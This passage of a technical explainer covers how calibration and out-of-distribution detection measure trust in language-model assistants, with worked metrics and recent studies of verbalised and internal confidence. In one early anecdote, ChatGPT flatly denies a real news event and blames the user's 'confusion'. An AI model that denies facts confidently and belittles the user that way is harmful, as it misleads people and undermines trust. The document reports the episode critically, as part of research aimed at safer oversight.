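# Calibration and out-of-distribution detection as measures of how far a language-model assistant can be trusted

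## What do calibration and out-of-distribution detection measure?

Calibration and out-of-distribution detection are two ways of judging how far to trust a machine-learning system, including a language-model assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Calibration compares the confidence attached to a set of answers with the share of those answers that are right. Out-of-distribution detection scores how much a new input differs from data on which the system is known to behave well. Both ideas are older than chatbots. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites an estimate that researchers have studied calibration for three-quarters of a century, and counts 82 major metrics. Work on language models mostly uses four or five of them.

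A case from January 2026 shows what the two measurements are for. On the morning of 3 January, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots why it had happened. WIRED used the free, default versions, according to the passage reproduced in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and, as Marcus relates in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, attributed the user's "confusion" to sensational headlines and social-media misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. The training data behind that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024, but stale data was only part of the problem. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that when the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia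 University, repeated the question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. CJR therefore blames the routing that determines when ChatGPT searches.

OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, could have learned of the risk in advance by testing calibration. Comparing the model's confidence in a few hundred answers about recent events with how often those answers were correct would have shown whether its emphatic denials are right as often as they sound. The test could not have identified this particular answer as wrong, because even a well-calibrated model is wrong one time in twenty when it is 95% confident. An out-of-distribution detector assesses each question individually. It might have flagged this one because the event came later than anything in the training data, or missed it because the question contained only familiar names in a familiar kind of sentence. Either a poor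 calibration result or a flag from the detector could have triggered a web search.

Three questions are easily confused: whether the model is confident, whether the input is unfamiliar, and whether the answer is wrong. Users care whether the answer is wrong, and both calibration and out-of-distribution detection give indirect evidence of that.

### Probabilities inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

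$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, which divides every logit before the conversion. Suppose that three tokens have the logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the leading token has a probability of 0.67. This falls to 0.51 at a temperature of 2, which flattens the probabilities, and rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens them. The order of the tokens does not change.

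Pretraining shapes these probabilities by adjusting the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The expected penalty is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, a standard result restated in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). There is therefore some reason to expect a pretrained model to be calibrated, at least about the next token of text like that in its training data.

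Assistant training comes afterwards and usually includes instruction tuning on examples of good replies, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to reward replies that people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Both forms of reinforcement learning reward the model for its replies, which does not by itself keep the model's probabilities accurate.

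Confidence is a number between 0 and 1, taken as the model's probability that its answer is correct. It differs from a next-token probability because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model asked about the first US president divides its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A researcher can compute confidence from token probabilities, ask the model to write it out, or train a separate estimator for it. The metrics below apply in the same way to all of these numbers.

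### Calibration on a hundred answers

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers can't check this at every confidence level with a finite test, so they group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct.

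Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers 90% confidence, and 48 of those are right. It gives the other 40 answers 60% confidence, and 24 of those are right. The 60%-confidence answers are perfectly calibrated, because 24 out of 40 is 60%, but the 90%-confidence answers are right only 80% of the time. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, would have one point on the diagonal and one below it.

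The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert$$

In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Mean confidence is 78% and accuracy is 72%, so overconfidence, the difference between them, is also 0.06. The two figures agree only because no bin is underconfident. ECE ignores the sign of each bin's gap, but an underconfident bin would offset an overconfident one in the overall difference.

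The root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b)^2}$$

In the example, the root-mean-square calibration error is √0.006, or about 0.077. It exceeds the ECE because squaring gives large gaps more weight. Kadavath and colleagues consider it better founded in theory than the ECE but less common in practice.

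The Brier score, which dates from 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% confidence, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the 100 answers is 19.8, so the Brier score, which is the average per answer, is 0.198.

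The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. This takes one line of algebra. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $c$, the expected cost is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the term $(c-p)^2$ depends on the reported confidence $c$, and it is zero when $c$ equals the actual accuracy $p$. For answers that are right 80% of the time, reporting 90% confidence gives an average squared error of 0.17, and reporting 80% gives 0.16.

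### Why a calibrated model can still be useless

The same algebra, applied to whole groups of answers, splits the Brier score into three parts:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{acc})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(1-\mathrm{acc})}_{\text{outcome variance}}$$

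Here acc without a subscript is the accuracy over all answers, and the split is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence. Calibration error, 0.006, is the square of the root-mean-square error above. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group departs from the overall 72%, and equals 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096. It is subtracted because users benefit when a model separates its good answers from its bad ones. Outcome variance is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 and depends only on overall accuracy. The sum is 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198, nearly all of which comes from how many questions the assistant got right rather than the quality of its confidence.

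Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, has a metric of its own, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

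An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 pairs and ties in 960. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would make the calibration much worse without changing the AUROC.

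The metrics come apart once the confidences or the accuracy change:

| 100 answers | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at 90% confidence, 40 at 60% | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| The same answers, with 90% lowered to 80% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| The same answers, all at 72% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 95 right, all at 100% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Random guesses among four options, all at 25% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

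An assistant that answers 72 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer 72% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers, describing a predictor that always outputs the base rate as perfectly calibrated yet degenerate. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, they trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward for accurate confidence, and its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The training had mostly shifted probability among a few dominant confidence values.

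Miscalibration is therefore the easier fault to fix. Lowering the confidence in the example from 90% to 80% brings the ECE to zero without any new information about which answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues made a similar correction to image classifiers by fitting a single temperature parameter on held-out labelled examples. For one 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, this reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predicted class.

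A low Brier score can also mislead. The assistant that is right 95 times and claims certainty every time scores 0.05, far better than the original, although its confidence identifies none of its five errors. The random guesser at the bottom of the table also beats the original, because outcome variance is greatest near 50% accuracy and falls on either side. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this guesser, which has an expected score of 0.1875, as the baseline for a test of 15 models. Two models with the same Brier score can differ in accuracy, calibration error and resolution, so a reader also needs at least the accuracy and the AUROC. *Confidence Bench* therefore oversimplifies when it treats lower Brier scores as better calibration, though it does report accuracy, ECE and the signed gap between confidence and accuracy.

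Unlike the Brier score, ECE has the weakness that its value depends on how the answers are binned. If 28 of the 40 answers at 60% confidence in the example were right, that bin would be underconfident by ten points and the other overconfident by ten, giving an ECE of 0.10. With all the answers in a single bin, mean confidence would be 78% and accuracy 76%, giving an ECE of only 0.02. Very small bins can make ECE too high. If 40 well-calibrated answers at 60% confidence are split into four bins of ten, the bins might contain 4, 6, 6 and 8 right answers by chance, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy would be 0.10 instead of zero. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes ECE as a biased estimator whose error depends strongly on the number of bins.

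Papers also calculate ECE differently. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use 10 bins of equal width, and Kadavath and colleagues use 10 bins with an equal number of predictions in each. For multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues count only the option that the model rates most likely, and they note that this yields a larger ECE than counting every option. The difference between an ECE of 0.05 in one paper and 0.08 in another may be due entirely to such choices.

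Small samples also add noise. If the true accuracy of the 40 answers at 60% confidence is 60%, the number of right answers will typically vary by about three from one test to the next, so a test of this size cannot distinguish a true accuracy of 55% from one of 65%. The shortfall at 90% confidence is more convincing, because a calibrated model would get about 54 of the 60 right, give or take two or three, and this one got 48. Lane recommends estimating the uncertainty of any calibration metric, for example by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new datasets from the original with replacement, recomputing the metric on each and looking at the spread.

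### What counts as unfamiliar

All of these figures describe a model on a particular set of questions. Suppose that 20 of the answers at 60% confidence concern history, with 18 right, and the other 20 concern this week's news, with 6 right. Together they are perfectly calibrated, because 24 of the 40 are right. But a user who asks only about the news gets answers at 60% confidence that are right 30% of the time. Lane describes a diagram that splits each bin into groups to expose this cancellation, but it can only help with questions in the test. An operator also needs to know whether a new question resembles the tested ones.

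Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses that problem. The reference distribution is the data used to judge whether an input is familiar. An input is in-distribution if it resembles that data and OOD if it doesn't. An OOD detector is a function that scores each input or conversation by how unlike the reference distribution it is.

The reference distribution determines what an OOD score means. For an assistant, it could be the pretraining text, the conversations used in assistant training, the questions in a safety test or an operator's ordinary traffic. A request in Welsh may be familiar relative to the pretraining text but unfamiliar relative to a safety test conducted in English. A claim that an input is OOD is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference distribution. For questions of trust, the relevant data are those on which someone has checked the assistant's behaviour.

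An operator sets a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. Recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it wrongly flags. If 50 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and the detector flags 40 of them, its recall is 0.8. If it also flags 95 of the 950 in-distribution inputs, its false-positive rate is 0.1. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either, so neither is very informative alone. AUROC, which is also used for calibration, summarises performance across all thresholds. Here it is the chance that a random OOD input scores above a random in-distribution one. A detector with an AUROC of 1 would separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones perfectly, but it may still fail to separate wrong answers from right ones.

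### The safety argument

The safety argument for measuring calibration and out-of-distribution detection is that trust in a system should vary with the input. Good average performance on a test does not justify relying on the system for every input, and people can supervise it sensibly only if they have some way to know where its competence ends.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues considered a system trained on one distribution, $p_0$, and deployed on another, $p^*$, a framing that later work adopted. Their main worry was that the system would perform badly on $p^*$ with high confidence. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its errors, as some of them had seen first-hand. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody flags the case for a doctor. Safety checks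 that rely on trained models can fail silently for the same reason. They therefore wanted the system to perform well on $p^*$ often, and to detect when it was performing badly so that it could act conservatively or request human input. Among other experiments, they proposed training a speech system on a standard dataset and making it well calibrated on noisy and accented speech, even if it was not accurate there.

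Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), treated calibration and anomaly detection as monitoring problems. They argued that people may defer to a model too much if they cannot tell when to trust it and when to override it, so a model should convey its domain of competence, the set of inputs it can handle. They compared the operators of future systems with the crews of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, who need detectors with high recall and few false alarms because people stop attending to an alarm that sounds too often. They also hoped that detectors would catch novel forms of misuse. At the time, they reported, detectors for large-scale images could not reliably flag random noise as anomalous, and calibration was harder on data unlike the training data than on ordinary test data. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) later applied both sets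 of problems to assistants.

The argument links unfamiliar inputs to error, but a model can fail on familiar inputs and succeed on unfamiliar ones. Some methods for handling a change of distribution assume that only the mix of inputs $x$ changes, while $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between an input and its correct answer $y$, stays fixed. This is the covariate shift assumption, which Amodei and colleagues called very strong and untestable. The Maduro question violates it, because the same words had one correct answer on 2 January 2026 and another the next day. A detector that examines only the words cannot detect that change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that familiar-looking inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions for prediction. It also warns that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish failure, because its importance depends on which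 features have changed, which behaviours matter for safety and how robust the system is to the change.

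## How is a model's confidence read?

No single number inside a language model records how sure it is of an answer. Researchers estimate its confidence in several ways, and two methods can give widely different results for the same answer. Some methods rate a particular answer, while others estimate whether the model will get the question right at all. The prompts of Kadavath and colleagues include a question that can illustrate all of these methods: who was the third president of the United States? The answer is Thomas Jefferson.

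### Seven methods and one question

Suppose a prompt lists three options, (A) James Monroe, (B) Thomas Jefferson and (C) John Adams, and stops where the letter should follow. The probability the model gives the token "B" is then its confidence in Jefferson. The model produces this probability in the course of answering, but it only measures how likely Jefferson is relative to the other options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), chose that option too rarely.

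Without options, the model writes an answer of several tokens. The probability of the whole string $s$, given the prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

The probability a model gives to an answer is split among the different ways of wording it. A model might give 0.5 to "Thomas Jefferson", 0.25 to "Jefferson" and 0.15 to "It was Thomas Jefferson", so that no wording gets more than 0.5 although the right man gets 0.9 in total. Longer wordings also tend to get lower probabilities, because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. Two tokens at 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. Many researchers therefore average the log-probability over the tokens, which gives those two strings the same score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic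 entropy*, note that this correction has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it.

P(True) avoids the problem of wording by using a question with only two possible answers. The researcher samples an answer from the model, say "James Monroe", puts it into a new prompt and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "A". In a fuller version, the prompt first lists five answers sampled from the model, such as Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington, so that the model can take the competing answers into account.

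P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a trained estimate of the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, made from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question and graded them. A question with 20 correct answers entered the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then trained the model, with an extra output called a head, to predict the label from the last token of the question. The training target is a success rate, which is not quite the same as knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked numbers in that range at random.

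Sampling can also give a confidence without any training. Suppose that the model answers the question ten times, and that seven answers mean Jefferson, two mean Adams and one means Monroe. The share that agree, 0.7, can serve as the confidence in Jefferson. Semantic entropy summarises the whole spread. A second language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. The entropy is then

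$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

where $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability of cluster $c$. It can come from adding up the string probabilities in the cluster and rescaling, or simply from counting answers, which is the "discrete" version. Counting gives −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. Ten answers that all meant Jefferson would score 0, and ten different presidents would score 2.30. Without the clustering, ten different wordings of "Jefferson" would also score 2.30. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so it can rank questions by uncertainty but needs converting before anyone can measure its calibration.

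Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes when asked how sure it is, as in "Thomas Jefferson, 95%". The request can come with the question, before the answer or after it. Models also express uncertainty through hedges such as "might" and by declining to answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares these two signals with numerical scores.

Lastly, researchers can use a probe to read confidence from the model's hidden activations. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called its activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on questions where they know whether the model was right.

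| Method | Access needed | Cost in use | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer label | Token probabilities | None beyond answering | An answer, against the other options |
| Answer string | Token probabilities | None beyond answering | One wording of an answer |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, or many sampled verdicts | One more run, plus any samples shown | An answer |
| P(IK) | Model weights and marked answers | One run on the question | The question |
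| Agreement | Text | Several more answers | An answer |
| Semantic entropy | Text, for the discrete version | About ten answers and the comparisons between them | The question |
| Verbalised confidence | Text | A few tokens or a second request | An answer, or the question if asked first |
| Probe | Activations and marked answers | Very little | The question or an answer, depending on the token it reads |

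The last column matters when a user already has a reply to judge. A low P(IK) or a high semantic entropy is a reason to doubt every answer to the question equally, including the correct one.

### Early comparisons

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on pretrained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, using trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and short programs. With no marked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Twenty marked examples improved it a great deal, more in calibration than in AUROC. Showing the model its other samples helped with short answers and much less with programs and written-out mathematics. The largest model's answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers in general, and this gap grew with model size. Models of every size judged the answers of smaller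 models more accurately than those of larger ones, perhaps because a capable model's mistakes are more plausible.

P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions held back from its training. It also changed with context. When the largest model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%, which rose to 78% once the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer. However, P(IK) could reflect how hard a question is in general instead of what this model knows. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two models with the same design but different pretraining data, and looked at questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477 respectively. The gap of about six points reflects some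 self-knowledge, but most of the signal seems to be general difficulty. P(IK) was also often poorly calibrated on kinds of task absent from its training.

Semantic entropy did better than either approach when Farquhar and colleagues tested six open assistant models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 400 questions from each of five question sets and sampled ten answers per question. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without clustering, and 0.687 for a probe that stood in for P(IK). The probe was a simple classifier on the model's final activations. It took less compute than retraining the whole model, as Kadavath and colleagues had done, so the result doesn't show how P(IK) itself would compare.

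The method detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, may name one variant of a protein in one reply and a different variant in the next. The method misses misconceptions learned from the training data, because the model repeats them consistently and they get a low entropy. It can also raise false alarms. In one case the clustering separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" and so counted a consistent answer as uncertain. Questions with several right answers, such as a request to name a civil rights leader, should cause similar errors, because the correct answers differ in meaning. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with unclustered entropy, which became worse at predicting success on programming problems as models grew, because the larger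 models wrote more varied correct programs.

To measure confidence in longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. This method beat P(True) overall, though P(True) did slightly better once the system withheld more than the most doubtful 20% of claims.

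*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad comparison of verbalised confidence. It tested five assistants on 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. The table gives the ECE of the model's own probabilities, then the ECE of the confidence it wrote alongside a single guess.

| Assistant | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Science (SciQ) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
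|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

Verbalised confidence was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 cases, although neither of these two methods was well calibrated on the misconceptions. The calibration error there fell to between 0.047 and 0.139 when the assistants chose phrases such as "likely" and Tian and colleagues gave each phrase the accuracy it had shown on separate questions with marked answers. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, reduced the error on the science questions to between 0.048 and 0.151 for all five assistants. Asking the model to reason step by step first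 did not help. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, better calibration came with worse results on two other measures. Its Brier score on trivia, measured after a temperature correction, worsened from 0.156 to 0.186. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the remaining answers are as a system drops the least confident ones, and verbalised confidence did worse on that measure for both trivia and science.

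Tian and colleagues could not see the closed assistants' token probabilities, so they estimated them from ten samples per question, using the share that gave the most common answer. Many people cite this work as showing that verbalised confidence beats token probabilities, but for these assistants it compared the confidence stated as a number with the agreement among sampled answers.

### What a 2026 test confirms

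The models in these comparisons are several generations old, and few studies have repeated them on current ones. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, did so on a small scale in September 2026, with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered 100 trivia questions and wrote a confidence with each answer. A second request asked for the probability that the answer was true, and three more requests repeated the question to measure agreement. After dropping one disputed question, they had these AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones:

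| Method | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence written with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability requested afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Verbalised confidence did better than agreement, as it mostly had in 2023. The order of the top two rows depends on the model, but DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight, so it could easily be chance. Meyer and colleagues call the second row P(True), but it is a number that the model wrote, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used the probability of a token. The third row is not a test of semantic entropy, because the matching relied on wording and listed aliases instead of meaning, and three samples allow only four levels of agreement, which produces many ties.

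The errors support the warning about consistent mistakes. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight matched all three extra samples. More sampling would not have exposed a misconception that the model repeats every time.

Meyer and colleagues also asked for confidence in the same fixed answers with a paraphrased request and, separately, by asking for the chance of being wrong. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold only because the wording changed.

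Marking errors also affected the results. Automatic marking had counted seven correct answers as wrong, including "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". When a confident, correct answer is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident. The researchers checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers marked correct would have stayed in the data and made the models look better than they were.

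### An accuracy signal that the written number misses

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) argue that a model's activations hold a better estimate of its accuracy than the number it writes, which would mean the problem is how the model turns that estimate into words. They tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. One prompt asked only for an answer, another asked the model to rate its chance of solving the problem from 0 to 100 without solving it, and a joint prompt asked for a rating followed by a solution.

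They used the answer-only prompt to fit a linear probe that predicts the model's success rate on each question over 50 attempts. In the pretrained Qwen model, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the success rate, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. They then used the rating-only prompt to fit a second probe that predicts the ratings. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in success, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in the ratings.

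The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity compares two such directions:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It stayed below 0.04 between the accuracy and rating probes at every layer, so moving the activations along the rating direction would barely change the accuracy probe's output. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's activations contain information about its accuracy, but its confidence ratings don't reflect it.

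Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so a cosine near zero is limited evidence that two signals are distinct. Two signals can also rise and fall together even when their probes point in different directions. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each signal and measured the angles between the two sets. The average angle was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with about 79 for random sets, so the two signals share little structure.

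But the choice of prompt affects the result. The two probes came from different prompts, so Miao and Ungar also compared directions within a single prompt. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings, and did the same for accuracy. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between the two directions rose to 0.26, a modest alignment. With the joint prompt, it fell as low as −0.63. They call this drop the "reasoning contamination effect", but written reasoning did not cause it. The joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model had written anything.

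To test whether the rating direction controls what the model writes, they used a method called contrastive activation addition. They asked for a rating of each question under 11 framings that encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question they subtracted the average activations behind ratings below 25% from those behind ratings above 75%, and then averaged the differences over all questions. While the model wrote its rating, they added the resulting vector to the activations $h$:

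$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the vector rescaled to the usual size of the activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the steering. On mathematics problems, Llama's average rating was 45% without steering, 18% at $\alpha = -0.75$ and 86% at $\alpha = 0.75$. Vectors taken from the pretrained models also changed the ratings of the versions trained as assistants.

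A fixed $\alpha$ would push every rating the same way, so Miao and Ungar chose a separate value for each question. They took the target rating from the accuracy probe, recalibrated on separate questions, and used a curve measured in advance to find the $\alpha$ that would bring the rating to that target. The final confidence was the average of 50 steered ratings. On the mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 14.9% to 3.7% for Llama, from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen. These are reductions by factors of about 4, 11 and 3, a wider range than the 4 to 7 they claim.

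Steering narrows the gap, but all the information about accuracy comes from the probe. The comparison leaves out the probe's own recalibrated output, which an operator with access to the activations could use without generating 50 ratings. The experiment is more valuable as evidence about how the model produces the written number. Miao and Ungar acknowledge that it also needs repeating on larger models.

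### A report of an internal state or a habit of wording?

A model could write "95%" because it has assessed its answer or because confident numbers usually follow answers of that kind. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for such an assessment in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind. They focused on the line break right after the answer, which the model processes before it reaches any request for a rating. When they copied the activations at that line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. The text of the question and answer stayed the same, and swaps between questions with similar ratings did not consistently raise or lower the rating.

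Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the flow of information inside the model. Cutting the link from where it writes the rating back to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting an irrelevant link. Cutting the link back to the line break changed about 21%. They conclude that the model assesses its answer when it finishes writing it and retrieves the result when asked, though they say other routes may contribute. They found similar effects in Qwen 2.5 7B and in a reasoning model, Magistral Small.

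This assessment reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's verbalised confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But verbalised confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75 for the average token log-probability. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the same pattern in four models. Verbalised confidence predicted correctness less well than a confidence based on token probabilities, and the correlation between them was only 0.3 to 0.4. Yet each improved predictions of when the model would decline to answer, which is hard to explain if the written number is only a habit of phrasing.

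Other results suggest that stated confidence reflects habit. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a compact circuit and reports that intervening on it substantially improves calibration. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen answer in 30 open models on eight classification tasks, and found an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. Remarks such as praise or criticism placed before the question raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the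 model's probabilities.

A model's stated confidence may still be informative despite the low correlation. Kumaran and colleagues found that verbalised confidence draws on more than token probabilities, and if a model writes 90% or 95% for nearly everything, those numbers cannot correlate strongly with any internal signal. Zhang and colleagues describe verbalised confidence as a lossy channel, which can preserve some of the order of the model's internal confidence without preserving its values.

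That description fits most of the evidence. The swap experiments are hard to reconcile with pure habit, and the effects of praise and rewording are hard to reconcile with a faithful report. The separation that Miao and Ungar found is compatible with both, partly because their models gave ratings before they had an answer to assess, whereas Gemma rated an answer it had already given. Verbalised confidence is best understood as a report of an internal assessment on a scale that training and the wording of the request can shift. It may therefore rank answers usefully even when the percentages are wrong.

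## Are pretrained models calibrated, and does scale help?

Pretrained models are usually well calibrated when they answer directly and researchers measure their confidence from token probabilities or repeated samples. In early multiple-choice tests, calibration improved with model size. In a newer, broader test that groups answers by meaning, small and large models were both well calibrated.

### Why predicting text favours calibration

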